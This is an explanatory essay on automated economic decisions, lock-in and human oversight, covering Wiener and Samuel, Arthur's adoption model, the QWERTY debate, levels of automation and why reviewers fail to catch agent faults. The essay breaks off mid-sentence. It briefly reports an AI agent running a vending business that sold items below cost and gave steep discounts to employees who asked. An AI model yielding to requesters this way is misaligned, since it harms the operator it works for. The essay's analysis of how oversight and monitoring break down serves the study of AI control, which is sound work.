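# Fast Automated Decisions and Economic Lock-in: Correcting Machine-Run Arrangements After Humans Leave the Loop

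## Automated economic decisions and the worry about correcting them

An automated economic decision is a choice about a price, trade, payment, loan or benefit that software makes and carries out under rules or goals people set beforehand. Banks, shops, exchanges and welfare offices use such software because it is cheap and fast, often much too fast for a person to check. Since at least 1960, people who build and study these machines have disagreed about what happens when a machine goes wrong, especially whether anyone will notice soon enough to correct it.

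An *automated decision system* is software that turns inputs into decisions with economic effect. It may follow fixed rules, apply a model trained on past data, or be an AI agent, meaning a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal without human approval at each step. An *economic arrangement* is a settled pattern of who gets, pays, owns or decides what. Examples include the going price of petrol in a town, the rules of a stock exchange, a web of supply contracts and a benefit scheme. An arrangement lasts beyond any single decision, but many decisions can together maintain or change it, even if each is too small to matter alone.

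### One order, from input to effect

In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden imagined telling an AI agent to "refill my fridge" (Breeden, 2026).

Suppose a household gives a software agent a payment card and a weekly grocery budget. The agent checks what is left in the fridge, what the household bought before and what nearby shops charge. Other software may have set those prices, since many online shops reprice automatically. The agent compares baskets, picks a shop and sends an order with a request for payment. The bank's system runs the request through a fraud model and approves or declines it within moments. If it approves, the shop's warehouse software reserves the groceries and a van sets out to deliver them.

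The order continues to have effects after the eggs are delivered. The shop's stock software counts it as demand, the pricing software may then change the price of eggs, and the agent has one more past purchase to draw on when it picks a shop next week. Many such orders together can amount to an economic arrangement. If ten million households hand their weekly shop to agents that favour the same two chains, then which shops get business, and on what terms, will have changed, possibly without anyone deciding that it should.

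The usual terms for human involvement in automated decisions refer to the *loop*, the cycle in which a system takes in data, acts, and takes in the results. A human is *in the loop* when they must approve each decision before it takes effect, as when a shopping agent fills the basket and the shopper presses "pay". A human is *on the loop* when they watch the system act and can intervene, like the attendant at a row of self-checkout tills. Humans are *out of the loop* when no one approves or watches individual decisions and people can act only on the system as a whole, if at all. Ordinary card payments mostly work this way. When a bank's software declines a card at a petrol station, no employee has looked at that purchase. Staff can change the fraud rules the next week, but by then the driver has already had to find another way to pay.

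The labels fit single decisions better than whole systems. A 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates their conduct, included a category for semi-autonomous AI. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, these models "can make a range of decisions on their own" but need a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Such a system has a human in the loop for the hard cases and perhaps nobody for the easy ones. Human oversight therefore depends heavily on how cases are sorted, which is often done by the software itself.

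### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

By 1960 automation was spreading fast. The historian Hong (2004) recounts in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), lectured on automation in Chicago in December 1959 and published the lecture in *Science* the following May.

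Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people may be unable to correct a machine that works much faster than they do, even if it is no cleverer than its makers. He wanted readers to give up the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and the inference that its makers can therefore change its course whenever they like. He granted that people might eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but it may finish the job long before they do, and their criticism would then come too late. Because humans act slowly, he wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified", as when a driver sees a wall and reacts but still hits it.

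Besides his argument about speed, Wiener held that human action depends on feedback, so the power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who doesn't know that it needs stopping. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he no longer senses the position of his body. His economic example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier.

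People could not count on foreseeing the trouble either. Wiener pointed to checkers programs at IBM that adjusted their own play by studying past games and, after ten to twenty hours of this, could beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that if people use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

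*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) reads this passage as an early statement of the problem of giving machines the right goals. That reading is correct, but Wiener's warning is conditional. He asked for near-certainty about the goal because people could no longer correct the machine. Where they still can, they can live with a goal that is only roughly right. His phrase also joins speed and irrevocability, which don't always occur together. Many fast actions can be reversed, such as a mistaken card charge, and some slow ones cannot. The bottle factory takes six months to ruin its owner, mostly because news arrives too late.

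Arthur Samuel, who had a personal stake because he had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage of his reply. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Its apparent intentions are those the programmer specified in advance, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer also supplied. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is also an illusion.

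This is a good argument against the idea of a machine that rebels, and it puts responsibility on the people who write the instructions. It is much weaker against the example of the bottle factory, which has no will of its own and does exactly what its owner told it to do. The difficulty is with Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions, because a programmer can supply every rule and still be unable to work out the consequences in the time available. Samuel specified how his checkers program should learn, for example, and it went on to outplay him. The two men therefore disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both traced what a machine does back to its makers, but they disagreed about whether that authorship gives the makers control while the machine is running. Wiener had the stronger case on that narrower point. In a later interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than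 Men?*, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness" rather than a machine uprising, and complained of people who had not grasped what machines can and cannot do.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and argued that some perplexing problems should, in justice, be given to machines. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) was still optimistic, judging that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good. The good is hard to dispute, but in the same comments he described the automatic factory Wiener had pictured as "still not fully realized", so in 1981 there was little record yet by which to judge the fears.

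### How far delegation has gone by late 2026

Much of economic life now runs on simple automation, without anyone approving each step. Fixed-rule software pays standing orders, and computers match buyers with sellers on exchanges. AI agents are newer, and firms have adopted them widely but mostly do not let them make the final decision.

Trading firms still appear to give AI agents little autonomy. Breeden reported in June that they mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Five months later, traders interviewed in St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, did not expect agents to replace them soon, citing the risk of a rogue agent and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in that forecast, but other reports from the same year fit it. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI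 Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February and March. According to InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI, but few let it call the shots*, 55% had built AI into at least one investment process, most often as an aid to efficiency or a "co-pilot", and few had given it real autonomy. Agentic trading, in which agents devise strategies as well as execute them, differs from older algorithmic trading, which executes orders by preset rules, so its limited use does not mean that people still place most trades by hand.

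In payments, Breeden found that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents to recommend purchases, with a human still carrying out the transaction. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate the transaction too. Many companies also limit what their agents can do. Every wholesale firm and 90% of the retailers covered by PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) let their agents look things up but not execute anything.

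Broader surveys give higher figures, but they are harder to interpret. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of the financial firms that responded were adopting agentic AI, with 29% only piloting it and 23% further along. Four of the respondents' five most common uses of AI were back-office functions. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The apparent conflict with the cautious picture is probably mostly a matter of wording, because "autonomy" can describe both an agent that files documents unattended and one that moves client money. The 2024 British survey used a more useful measure, the degree of automated decision-making. Some 55% of AI uses involved at least some,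 and only 2% were fully autonomous, mostly in functions of small consequence, as The Stack reported. Those numbers are now old. A successor survey that covers agents went out in 2026, with results due by the end of the year, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*.

Companies are giving AI agents more work and autonomy, though how much is less clear. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents at large companies reported scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. In August 2025, virtually no chief product officers would have given agents significant autonomy, but when PYMNTS (2026) reported on the question again in January, nearly 40% of firms were willing to allow some. Willingness is easier than deployment, but *Wall Street banks promoting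 AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes large American banks starting to assign agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management.

As agents do more, it becomes harder for people to approve each action. Breeden told the central bankers that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. She also raised the possibility of market-wide stops for faulty AI models. In software engineering, the most mature use of AI in finance, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concluded that AI now produces so much code, so quickly, that manual review is becoming less effective. Among traditional financial institutions, 60% named the loss of human oversight as a risk, compared with 42% of regulators.

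### Whether, when and afterwards

Discussions of "human control" tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether humans can intervene at all. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory can, since the machinery has a switch and the owner has the right to use it. A household can likewise take the payment card away from its shopping agent.

Whether they can intervene in time is a separate question, and the bottle factory fails on it. That depends on how soon the decisions take effect and how soon anyone learns that they are wrong. Automation can worsen both by speeding up the action and removing people who might have noticed something odd. On the second point, Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* quotes the Cambridge researchers, who write that as decision-making becomes more automated, "errors become harder to detect".

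Whether people can intervene in time does not determine whether they can change the arrangement afterwards. If the shopping agent orders forty cartons of eggs and nobody stops the delivery, the shop can still take the eggs back and refund the money by the next day. Now suppose the agent makes no mistakes. Over several years, most households in a town come to shop through it, the shops rebuild their ordering systems around its technical standard, and those that refuse close down. Each household could have cancelled any of its orders in time. Yet if the agent's operator then raises its fees, the town may find it very costly to go back to shopping any other way, a condition economists call lock-in. Speed may have helped the agent spread, but the town is locked in because some shops have closed and the rest have rebuilt their systems, and those changes would be just as hard to reverse if every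 order had waited a day for someone's approval.

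## What lock-in means and how it arises

The town that cannot easily give up its shopping agent is in a position that economists began to analyse closely in the 1980s, using typewriters and railways as examples. They start from *path dependence*. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, some of them small or accidental. Much of economic life is path dependent, mostly without harm. *Lock-in* is a stronger condition, in which the range of likely outcomes shrinks greatly and stays small, so that leaving the present arrangement is costly, improbable or impossible.

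### Three conditions from the typewriter

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) asked why computer keyboards still use the letter layout of a typewriter from the 1870s. Christopher Sholes had rearranged the keys to stop the type bars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. The machine sold badly for years, and David estimated that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Inventors were already building typewriters without the bars that jammed. Some of these had a layout David thought more sensible, with ten letters in the home row that can spell over 70% of English words. Even so, by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

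David's explanation was touch typing, which used the Remington layout from its beginnings in the late 1880s. Touch typing gave the industry three features that together locked the layout in. The first was *technical interrelatedness*, meaning that a typewriter and a typist's memory of the keys are parts of one system, and each is of little use unless it matches the other. The second was *economies of scale* across that system, a form of increasing returns. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY a better layout to learn, and each typist who learned it made the machine a better buy. The third was *quasi-irreversibility of investment*, meaning that past investments are hard to undo. Makers could change a keyboard for little money, but typists could not easily retrain their fingers, so makers fitted their keyboards to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining,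 since a retrained typist could take the skill to another firm.

The conditions produce lock-in in combination, as the economic historian Douglas Puffert shows with railway gauge, the distance between the rails. George Stephenson, the British engineer, took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. None of the early equipment is still in use, so if durable equipment had been the only obstacle, railways could have changed gauge as it wore out. But track and rolling stock wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever remains. Much of the difficulty is in getting railways to change together, since a line that changes alone loses the benefit of running trains over its neighbours' track.

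The town with the shopping agent meets all three of David's conditions. The shops' ordering systems have to fit the agent's standard, every household that joins gives shops more reason to adopt it, and reopening a closed shop is expensive. None of the conditions concerns speed, and QWERTY took about twenty years to become the dominant keyboard layout.

### Two products and a queue of customers

A model by the economist W. Brian Arthur, on whose work David drew, helps explain how small accidents can settle such a contest. Arthur presented an early version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and the version economists usually cite in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

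Customers arrive one at a time to replace an old machine. Each must choose technology A or B and then keep it. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Everyone picks whichever is better for them at that moment, without waiting or guessing what others will do later. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers. The order of arrival depends on small events such as whose old machine breaks first, and to an outside observer each new customer is equally likely to prefer A or B.

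Suppose each technology is worth 10 to the people who naturally prefer it and 6.5 to the others, plus 1 for every person who already has it. (The numbers are only for easy arithmetic.)

| Customer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally prefers A | 10 + adopters of A | 6.5 + adopters of B |
| Naturally prefers B | 6.5 + adopters of A | 10 + adopters of B |

A customer who prefers B still buys it when A is three adopters ahead, because the lead adds only 3 to A's relative value and the preference for B is worth 3.5. When A is four ahead, that customer buys A. In general, customers buy the product they like less once its lead exceeds the strength of their preference divided by the value each adopter adds, which here is 3.5 divided by 1.

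The only number left to follow is A's lead, the number of people who have adopted A minus the number who have adopted B. It starts at zero. While it stays between −3 and +3, all customers follow their own preference, so the lead follows a random walk, going up or down by one with equal probability. At +4, people who prefer B start buying A too. Every later customer then chooses A and the lead can only grow, which makes +4 an *absorbing barrier*. There is another at −4, where every later customer chooses B.

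The walk reaches one of the two barriers after 16 choices on average. If the lead is *d*, the next choice makes it *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, and the average of (*d* + 1)² and (*d* − 1)² is *d*² + 1, so the square of the lead grows by one per choice on average. Since the square is always 16 when the walk ends, the average walk lasts 16 choices. Slightly more than half of walks end within 12 choices, but about one in twenty is still undecided after 40.

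Arthur concluded that even an observer who knows everyone's preferences cannot predict which technology will win, that the winner need not be the better one, and that early accidents never average out. These conclusions depend on a technology's value continuing to rise as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. When adoption has that effect, no technology's lead grows beyond a certain limit, and the technologies share the market. They may also share it if the gains from adoption level off.

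### The same contest at one choice a second

The average contest in this example takes 16 months at one choice a month and 16 seconds at one choice a second. Arthur's model counts choices and does not measure time, so he made no claim about speed, but the comparison illustrates how faster decisions shorten the time for correction. A regulator that needs three months to notice a drift and act will always be in time in the monthly market, where lock-in takes at least four choices, but will be too late in practically every case in the faster market.

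The wait also depends on how strongly customers hold their preferences, and it grows with the square of the lead that would make them switch. Puffert gives an example in which the preferred technology starts at 10 and the other at 8, and each gains 1 for every ten adopters. Customers then stay with their preferred technology until the rival leads by more than 20 adopters, and the average contest takes a little over 400 choices. That is about 35 years at one choice a month, or about seven minutes at one a second.

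Correction also gets more expensive the later it comes. When A has just reached a lead of four, a subsidy slightly above 0.5 is enough to win back the people who naturally prefer B. Each further sale of A adds 1 to the subsidy needed, so at a lead of 40 it has to exceed 36.5. Those 36 extra sales take three years at one a month and 36 seconds at one a second. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a technology that the market has shut out, while a large one may drive out the winner instead. He thought a government with a clear favourite does best to give it an advantage at the outset.

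In this illustration, faster choosing does not make lock-in more likely, since the contest still takes 16 choices and each side still wins half the time. The calculation also assumes that the benefits of adoption build up as fast as the choices do, but shops do not rebuild their ordering systems every second, even if their software places an order every second. Arthur's customers keep what they buy, whereas a program that picks its supplier again each second, at no cost, makes many choices without committing anyone. Speed shortens the time for correction only where each fast decision has effects that are hard to undo.

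### Whether a harmful lock-in must be remediable

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of David and Arthur, thought the theory treated several different things as one. In their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they divided path dependence into three degrees and illustrated them with the contest between the VHS and Beta home video formats.

If the two formats were equally good and VHS won by luck, the result is *first-degree* path dependence, in which history mattered but nobody lost by it. If Beta later proved better in ways that buyers could not have known at the time, the path dependence is *second-degree*: people may regret the outcome, but nobody made an avoidable mistake. It is *third-degree* only if there is, or was, a feasible way to recognise and reach a better outcome, and the gain would exceed the full cost of getting there. Third-degree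 harm is therefore *remediable*. They argued that only remediable harm is a serious objection to the view that markets lead to efficient results.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that much remediable harm exists, because someone could profit by correcting it. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3. The first customer chooses A and so does everyone afterwards, although B would give more total value to any group of more than 61. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that someone who foresaw this could acquire B, subsidise the early customers and recover the money from later ones. Arthur had ruled this out by assuming that nobody owned either technology. But their answer requires an owner with good foresight, and Puffert points out that the disputed cases typically involve imperfect foresight, which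 is especially common with new products.

The history of home video favours the critics, because Sony's head start gave it little protection against a product that buyers preferred. Sony began selling Beta recorders in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS cassettes were larger and could record for longer. A four-hour VHS machine went on sale in the summer of 1977, and within months it was outselling Beta.

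David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that third-degree path dependence is hardly a coherent idea. He asked why rational people would stay in a bad arrangement if they all knew that the gains from leaving would exceed the costs, including the cost of organising the move. By lock-in he and Arthur had meant only that a system enters a "trapping region", which it cannot leave without an outside shock or a change in the underlying relationships. Being trapped may be good, bad or neither. David added that governments can sometimes remedy what private bargaining cannot, though the remedy may cost more than it is worth. Where escape is too expensive to be worthwhile, part of the expense may result from earlier choices that could have gone differently.

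David's position on what "lock-in" means is the more useful one for automated decisions. The remediability test helps show whether someone ought to act now, and it guards against calling everything old a mistake. But suppose the operator of the shopping agent makes leaving so expensive that the town does better to stay and pay the higher fees. Unless people could have foreseen and prevented this, the harm no longer counts as remediable, although the town is more firmly stuck than before. It is better to ask separately whether an arrangement is locked in and whether changing it would be worth the cost.

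### What the keyboard evidence supports

David cited QWERTY as a case of the market settling on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The Navy reportedly found that retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. But Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior.

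*Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) criticizes the Navy study of Dvorak keyboards. In that study, fourteen typists spent 83 hours retraining on Dvorak machines and went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others who had extra training on QWERTY started at 29 and gained 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. *Typing Errors* calculates that averaging the first four tests by itself removed almost half of the measured QWERTY gain. It adds that Dvorak, who held the patent, reportedly conducted the experiment himself.

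A later, more careful government trial, the General Services Administration's *A comparative experiment in simplified keyboard retraining and standard keyboard supplementary training* (1956), compared ten typists who retrained on Dvorak with ten who received identical instruction on QWERTY. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page on an MIT website, the retrained typists eventually matched their old QWERTY speeds but did not exceed them. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage for Dvorak of 2 to 6% at most. Kay (2013) went further in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concluding that QWERTY and its French and German relatives met their users' needs very efficiently.

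David (1999) defended his case in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*. He argued that his critics reasoned in a circle when they inferred that Dvorak could not be worth adopting because firms had not adopted it. He also asked why the burden of proof should fall only on people who doubt that markets reach the best outcome. He argued that to establish path dependence, a historian needs to show that several stable paths were open and that nobody chose among them with the eventual result in view.

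He may well be right about that narrower claim. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's account of how typing instruction spread QWERTY. They argued that makers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that the makers did so in the years that mattered. QWERTY is therefore a plausible example of path dependence, though not a good example of an expensive mistake. Such mistakes may be uncommon. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory markets that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up to test whether people would stay with an inferior product. They found no instance of it. Laboratory markets have no ageing equipment such as railway wagons, however, and Puffert regards Britain's "coal wagon problem" as a strong example of inefficiency. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking the undersized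 British wagons in 1915.

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

Researchers who study the long-term future also apply the term "lock-in" to whole civilisations. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the world locked in at a given time if an exceptionally well-informed observer would have been notably uncertain about its long-run form before then, but would give far fewer possibilities a real chance afterwards. The paper is mainly about AI-run institutions that could last indefinitely, but its definition also fits Arthur's two technologies. A's chance of taking the market is 50% when the lead is zero, 75% at +2, 87.5% at +3 and 100% at +4.

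The three chose this definition over one by the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom lock-in means that key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Ord's wording requires deciding whose ability to make changes should count, which is often difficult. They acknowledge that their own definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes its first idea from one that has thought for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind, but remains willing to.

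The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls their definition the best he knows but sees no sharp boundary between lock-in and other path dependence. The rising percentages in Arthur's contest show why the boundary isn't sharp. His more important point for economic arrangements is that a state of affairs may persist because those in power won't end it, even though they could change their views and do so.

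The operator of the shopping agent is in that position, since it could lower its fees tomorrow but doesn't want to, while the households want lower fees but can't leave. This difference matters for choosing a remedy, though not for forecasting next year's fees, which stay high either way. Helping all the shops switch standards at once would make it possible for the households to leave. Overcoming the operator's unwillingness requires something else, such as a law or a competitor that makes high fees unprofitable.

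### Losses, habits and deliberate commitments

A single irreversible loss is one of several conditions that look like lock-in. If a payment program sends money to a thief, the money may be gone for good, but the next payment can go elsewhere. Finnveden and his co-authors do count human extinction as a lock-in event, because it settles everything that follows. Few economic losses have such broad effects, but some do narrow later choices, as when the last shop that takes orders by telephone closes.

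Ordinary inertia can also keep an arrangement going for years. A household may leave its savings in an account that pays almost no interest, even though it could move them in an afternoon. Old machinery may stay in service because it is already paid for. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it lasts no longer than the machinery. In such cases, a modest effort or simply waiting is enough to bring change.

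People also deliberately make some arrangements hard to change. A borrower takes a fixed-rate mortgage so that the payments stay the same, and a country may require a two-thirds majority to amend its constitution. Finnveden and his co-authors think it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting. This kind of stability leaves a usable way out for the people who live under the institution. If only those who profit from an arrangement can use the way out, everyone else may still be locked in.

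### Three tests for later cases

One way to test for lock-in is to identify which particular people or bodies could change the arrangement, whether each could act alone, and whether they want to. Naming "the users" is not enough, because they can seldom act together without an organiser.

Another factor is the burden of changing the arrangement and who would bear it. The burden includes the price of new equipment, the effort of getting others to move at the same time, and any service people would lose in the meantime. It may be trivial for an operator but ruinous for its customers.

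The remaining test is how long both answers have held, which can differ greatly from the age of the arrangement. An old arrangement may always have been easy to leave, while a new one can become hard to leave in under a minute if Arthur's contest runs at one choice a second. If the cost of leaving has been high for only a week, the cause may be a passing disruption.

By these tests, computer users today are barely locked in to QWERTY. Anyone who works alone can change the layout in the settings and retrain for a few weeks, and switching layouts was already possible on the Apple IIc in the 1980s. In the town, by contrast, no household can change the arrangement by itself, and the operator could change it but profits from leaving it alone. The cost of getting out includes new ordering systems for every surviving shop and new premises for the ones that closed. It became that high when the last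 independent shops closed, regardless of how long the agent had been taking orders.

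## What human control of an automated decision requires

A person can have the right to overrule a machine but rarely be able to do it well. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to approve, override or stop what a system does. *Effective control* is the power, knowledge, time and motive to change what it does. Suppose a loan officer works at a bank that scores applications with a credit model. The officer has ninety seconds for each file, sees the score without the reasons behind it, and must justify in writing every departure from the model's advice. On the bank's organisation chart the officer decides each loan, but the officer will follow the model's advice on nearly all of them. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, the officer has formal authority but little effective control.

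### Ten levels of automation

Engineers have long used finer distinctions than "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, drew up a scale of ten levels of automation. Its best-known version appears in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The right-hand column below is only a rough match.

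| Level | What the computer does | Human position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person does it all | In the loop |
| 2 | Lists all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Recommends one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop |
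| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts, and takes no account of the person | Out of the loop |

A system's level of automation in use may differ from the level in its design documents. Suppose a shopping agent gives a household two seconds to veto a basket of forty items. The agent is level 6 by design, but it works as level 7 because nobody can read forty items in two seconds.

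Parasuraman and his co-authors also pointed out that a system gathers information, analyses it, selects a decision and carries it out, and that each of these functions can have its own level of automation. The bank might automate the gathering and scoring almost completely and leave the decision at level 4. The officer then decides, but from the information the software collected. If the software failed to read a payslip, the officer judges the applicant without it and may have no way of knowing it existed.

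*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents ranging from those that need human confirmation for every action to those that carry out many steps without it.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The scale describes how a designer has divided the work, but not whether the person can do their share. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, proposed a test for that in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met.

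*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button is broken or if staff ignore objections by default. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is going wrong and which action would help. *Self-control* is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which a person may lose through exhaustion or because the job is too dull to hold anyone's attention. An overseer with *fitting intentions* wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight.

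Time is not on the list, but having too little of it can take away two of the listed conditions, knowledge and power, from an overseer who formally has both. Sterz and colleagues explain that an overseer with a few seconds to react to a warning may not manage to understand it, and one with a split second to override a decision may not even reach the button.

Motive is easy to overlook because it usually fails without anyone meaning harm. One of the group's examples is a hiring manager who must also guard against unfair rankings. If the only remedy for unfairness is to interview extra candidates who look weaker, the manager's two duties conflict. Paperwork can also weaken motive. An overseer who has to file a report after each override, like the loan officer, may let a doubtful decision pass. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which takes up the same four conditions,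 adds that interface designers can't prevent ill will but can make suitable motives more likely by making the work satisfying.

All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. This vagueness is deliberate, but it means that applying the test is not enough to certify an overseer. Somebody also has to find out whether a particular person, with a particular screen and workload, catches the faults that matter.

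### One reviewer and 36,000 actions an hour

Workload alone can make human control impossible, however capable the overseer is. An agent that proposes ten actions a second makes 36,000 proposals an hour. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each gets through 120 an hour, a third of one percent of the total. Reviewing every proposal would take 300 people working without a pause, or 1,260 if the agent runs day and night and each reviewer works forty hours a week.

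Hiring reviewers would still slow the agent down. Each action has to wait half a minute for review, so a task of a hundred steps, each depending on the result of the last, would take about fifty minutes instead of ten seconds. A firm that bought the agent for its speed is unlikely to accept that delay.

The obvious alternative is for a single reviewer to check actions at random. Suppose the reviewer recognises every fault on sight. If one action in a thousand is faulty, the reviewer needs 1,000 checks on average to find a faulty one, which takes a little over eight hours. By then the agent has taken 300,000 actions, about 300 of them faulty. If one in a hundred is faulty, the reviewer finds the first after fifty minutes on average, but the agent has again taken about 300 faulty actions. The number is the same for any fault rate because it depends only on how many actions the agent takes for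 each one the reviewer checks. It doubles if the reviewer recognises only half of the faults they see.

Software can also select the cases most worth a person's time, as Sterz and colleagues suggest. But to fit one reviewer's capacity in this example, the filter has to let 299 of every 300 actions through without human review. Whoever sets and tests the filter then has more control over the outcome than the reviewer. If another machine does the filtering, someone has to oversee that machine too.

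Even the 1,260 reviewers would miss some faults, because these are visible only across many decisions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked. It also repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. A reviewer who saw only one discount might well have approved it, since shopkeepers often give discounts. Performance in the company's offices improved substantially in a later trial with better models and oversight tools.

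### Why watching fails even when there is time

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why a person with only one machine to watch may also do badly. She observed that designers often automate a task because they think operators are slow and unreliable, then leave them whatever can't be automated, which tends to be the hardest part. Designers also ask operators to check that the machine is working. But research on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators who seldom take over also get out of practice.

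Bainbridge also argued that if designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than the operator can, using more information. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge in a general way whether the results look acceptable. This argument applies more strongly to today's systems than to the industrial plants she wrote about.

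A reliable machine also makes careful checking feel pointless. *Automation bias* is the habit of accepting a machine's answer instead of investigating for oneself. It is partly sensible, because a person who has watched a system get things right for months has good reason to spend their attention elsewhere. When nothing bad happens as a result, the inattention can become what Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". A reviewer who meets a fault about once a shift, as in the sampling example, is especially prone to this.

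In a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless, missed some excellent applicants and made worse decisions than recruiters with a poorer AI or none, according to the management scholar Ethan Mollick, whom Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*.

But not everyone relies too heavily on the machine. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a fact-checking experiment in which 1,501 American adults each judged thirty statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw an AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true, and could then search the web before answering. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at a further $20. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in July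 2024. The economists had adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely to be true were true.

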